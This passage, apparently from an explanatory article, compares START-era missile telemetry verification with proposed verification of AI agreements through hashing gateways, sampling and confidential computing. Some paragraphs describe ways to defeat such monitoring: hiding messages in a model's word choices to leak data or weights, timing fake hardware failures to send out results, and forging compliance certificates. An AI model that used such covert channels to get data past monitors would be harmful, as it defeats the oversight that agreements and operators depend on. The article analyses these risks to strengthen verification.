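4. The developer stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer delivers the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and report whether it followed the rules. The verifier never sees the data.

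The hashes would guard against forgery, as the open broadcasts did under START. In some ways they would work better, because the gateway would hash everything that passed through it and the hashes would not reveal the contents.

The verifier would need to check only a small sample of records. If 0.1 percent of them are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. But if only one in a million is false, the chance drops to about 0.3 percent. Random checking is therefore good at catching sustained cheating but would probably miss a single forbidden conversation.

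Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be fairly cheap. They also expect the cost of storing the data to be negligible for a modern data centre. These estimates don't include the cost of guarding the building or running the secure facility.

The complete design still needs testing in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link into a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built similar filters that work at full speed, so speed is probably not the hardest problem.

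Hidden messages in a model's answers are a more serious problem. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same words, so a cheating developer could use the model's choice among plausible words as a code. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would largely prevent this, and some developers have already made progress on it.

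The developer could also fake hardware failures at chosen moments, which would leak only about a thousand bits a day. That is far too little to steal a model, but it could be plenty for sending out research results. If a secret experiment compares two training methods, a single bit is enough to show which is better. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it does not directly prevent the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues therefore say that it needs other checks on how the chips are being used.

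### Where the comparison breaks down

The gateway would have to be built to provide a check that missile tests allowed naturally. The Soviet Union could encrypt its signals, but it couldn't stop American radars from tracking its missiles. A government that left an AI agreement could switch off the gateway, and the verifier would have no equivalent of the radar track. AI records would therefore be hardest to authenticate when relations are bad and authentication matters most.

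Missile tests were also few enough to follow individually, whereas a data centre can start a training run at any hour. To be confident that it had not missed a run, a verifier would first need to know where all the chips were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracking samples of chips from factory to destruction.

The people working on an AI project may be the nearest substitute for radar. OpenAI's paper on its 2023 model GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported a violation. Whistleblowing doesn't depend on new technology, and a government would struggle to hide a large project from everyone working on it. But this protection will weaken as AI does more of the engineering.

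Another difference is what can be measured. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. An operation count is fairly close to such a measurement, but a judgment that a model is dangerous is not, and researchers' methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle a disagreement about it.

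Finally, the secrets belong to companies that compete with one another at home as well as abroad. Under START, each government mainly worried about what the other would learn, and a ban on publication kept the data from everyone else. An engineer who has seen an efficient training method might be able to use it within weeks, perhaps at a new employer, whereas an analyst who had read a Russian tape could hardly use it that soon, because a new missile took years to develop. Companies may trust a neutral inspector more than a foreign government, but the inspector would lack the great powers' intelligence services.

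Competition also gives companies a reason to accept verification. Harack argues that industry-wide safety rules need strong evidence of compliance, because otherwise a company could gain an advantage by breaking them in secret.

### Can software filter better than a treaty?

Harack makes a good case that a program can check secret records without disclosing them. A human inspector who sees a secret may remember it, whatever the treaty allows, but both sides can inspect a program "down to the byte" before it runs and confirm that it won't keep or transmit anything except the answer.

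Under START, a program on a computer that both sides trusted could have calculated a missile's throw-weight from its full telemetry and reported only whether it was within the limit, keeping the engine data secret.

But a program can check only what someone has written into it. To settle the SS-25 dispute, it would have needed a rule, written before the first flight, on whether test instruments counted towards throw-weight. Without one, the losing side would have rejected the result, and neither government would have had any data to argue from. Recipients of telemetry under START could also spot something odd in an unnamed channel and ask about it, which a verifier who receives only the word "pass" cannot do.

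Security is the other big worry. Harack concedes that confidential computing was not designed to withstand attacks by the great powers, and that it might be foolish to bet against the United States or China breaking it. A hidden flaw could let a cheat produce false certificates of compliance, which would be worse than an openly vague rule because the other side would believe them. For the most sensitive secrets, Harack recommends checking hashed records in a neutral data centre that both sides guard, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Harack expects a robust system to take a few more years of research and engineering.

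Software is therefore most promising for narrow questions, such as whether a declared run stayed under a limit or a model failed a particular test. It is least suitable for rules about the purpose of research, where people would probably still have to read the code and argue about it. An agreement could use programs for routine checks and let human inspectors examine the underlying records only when the two sides dispute a result. This would disclose more than necessary, but much less than opening every log.
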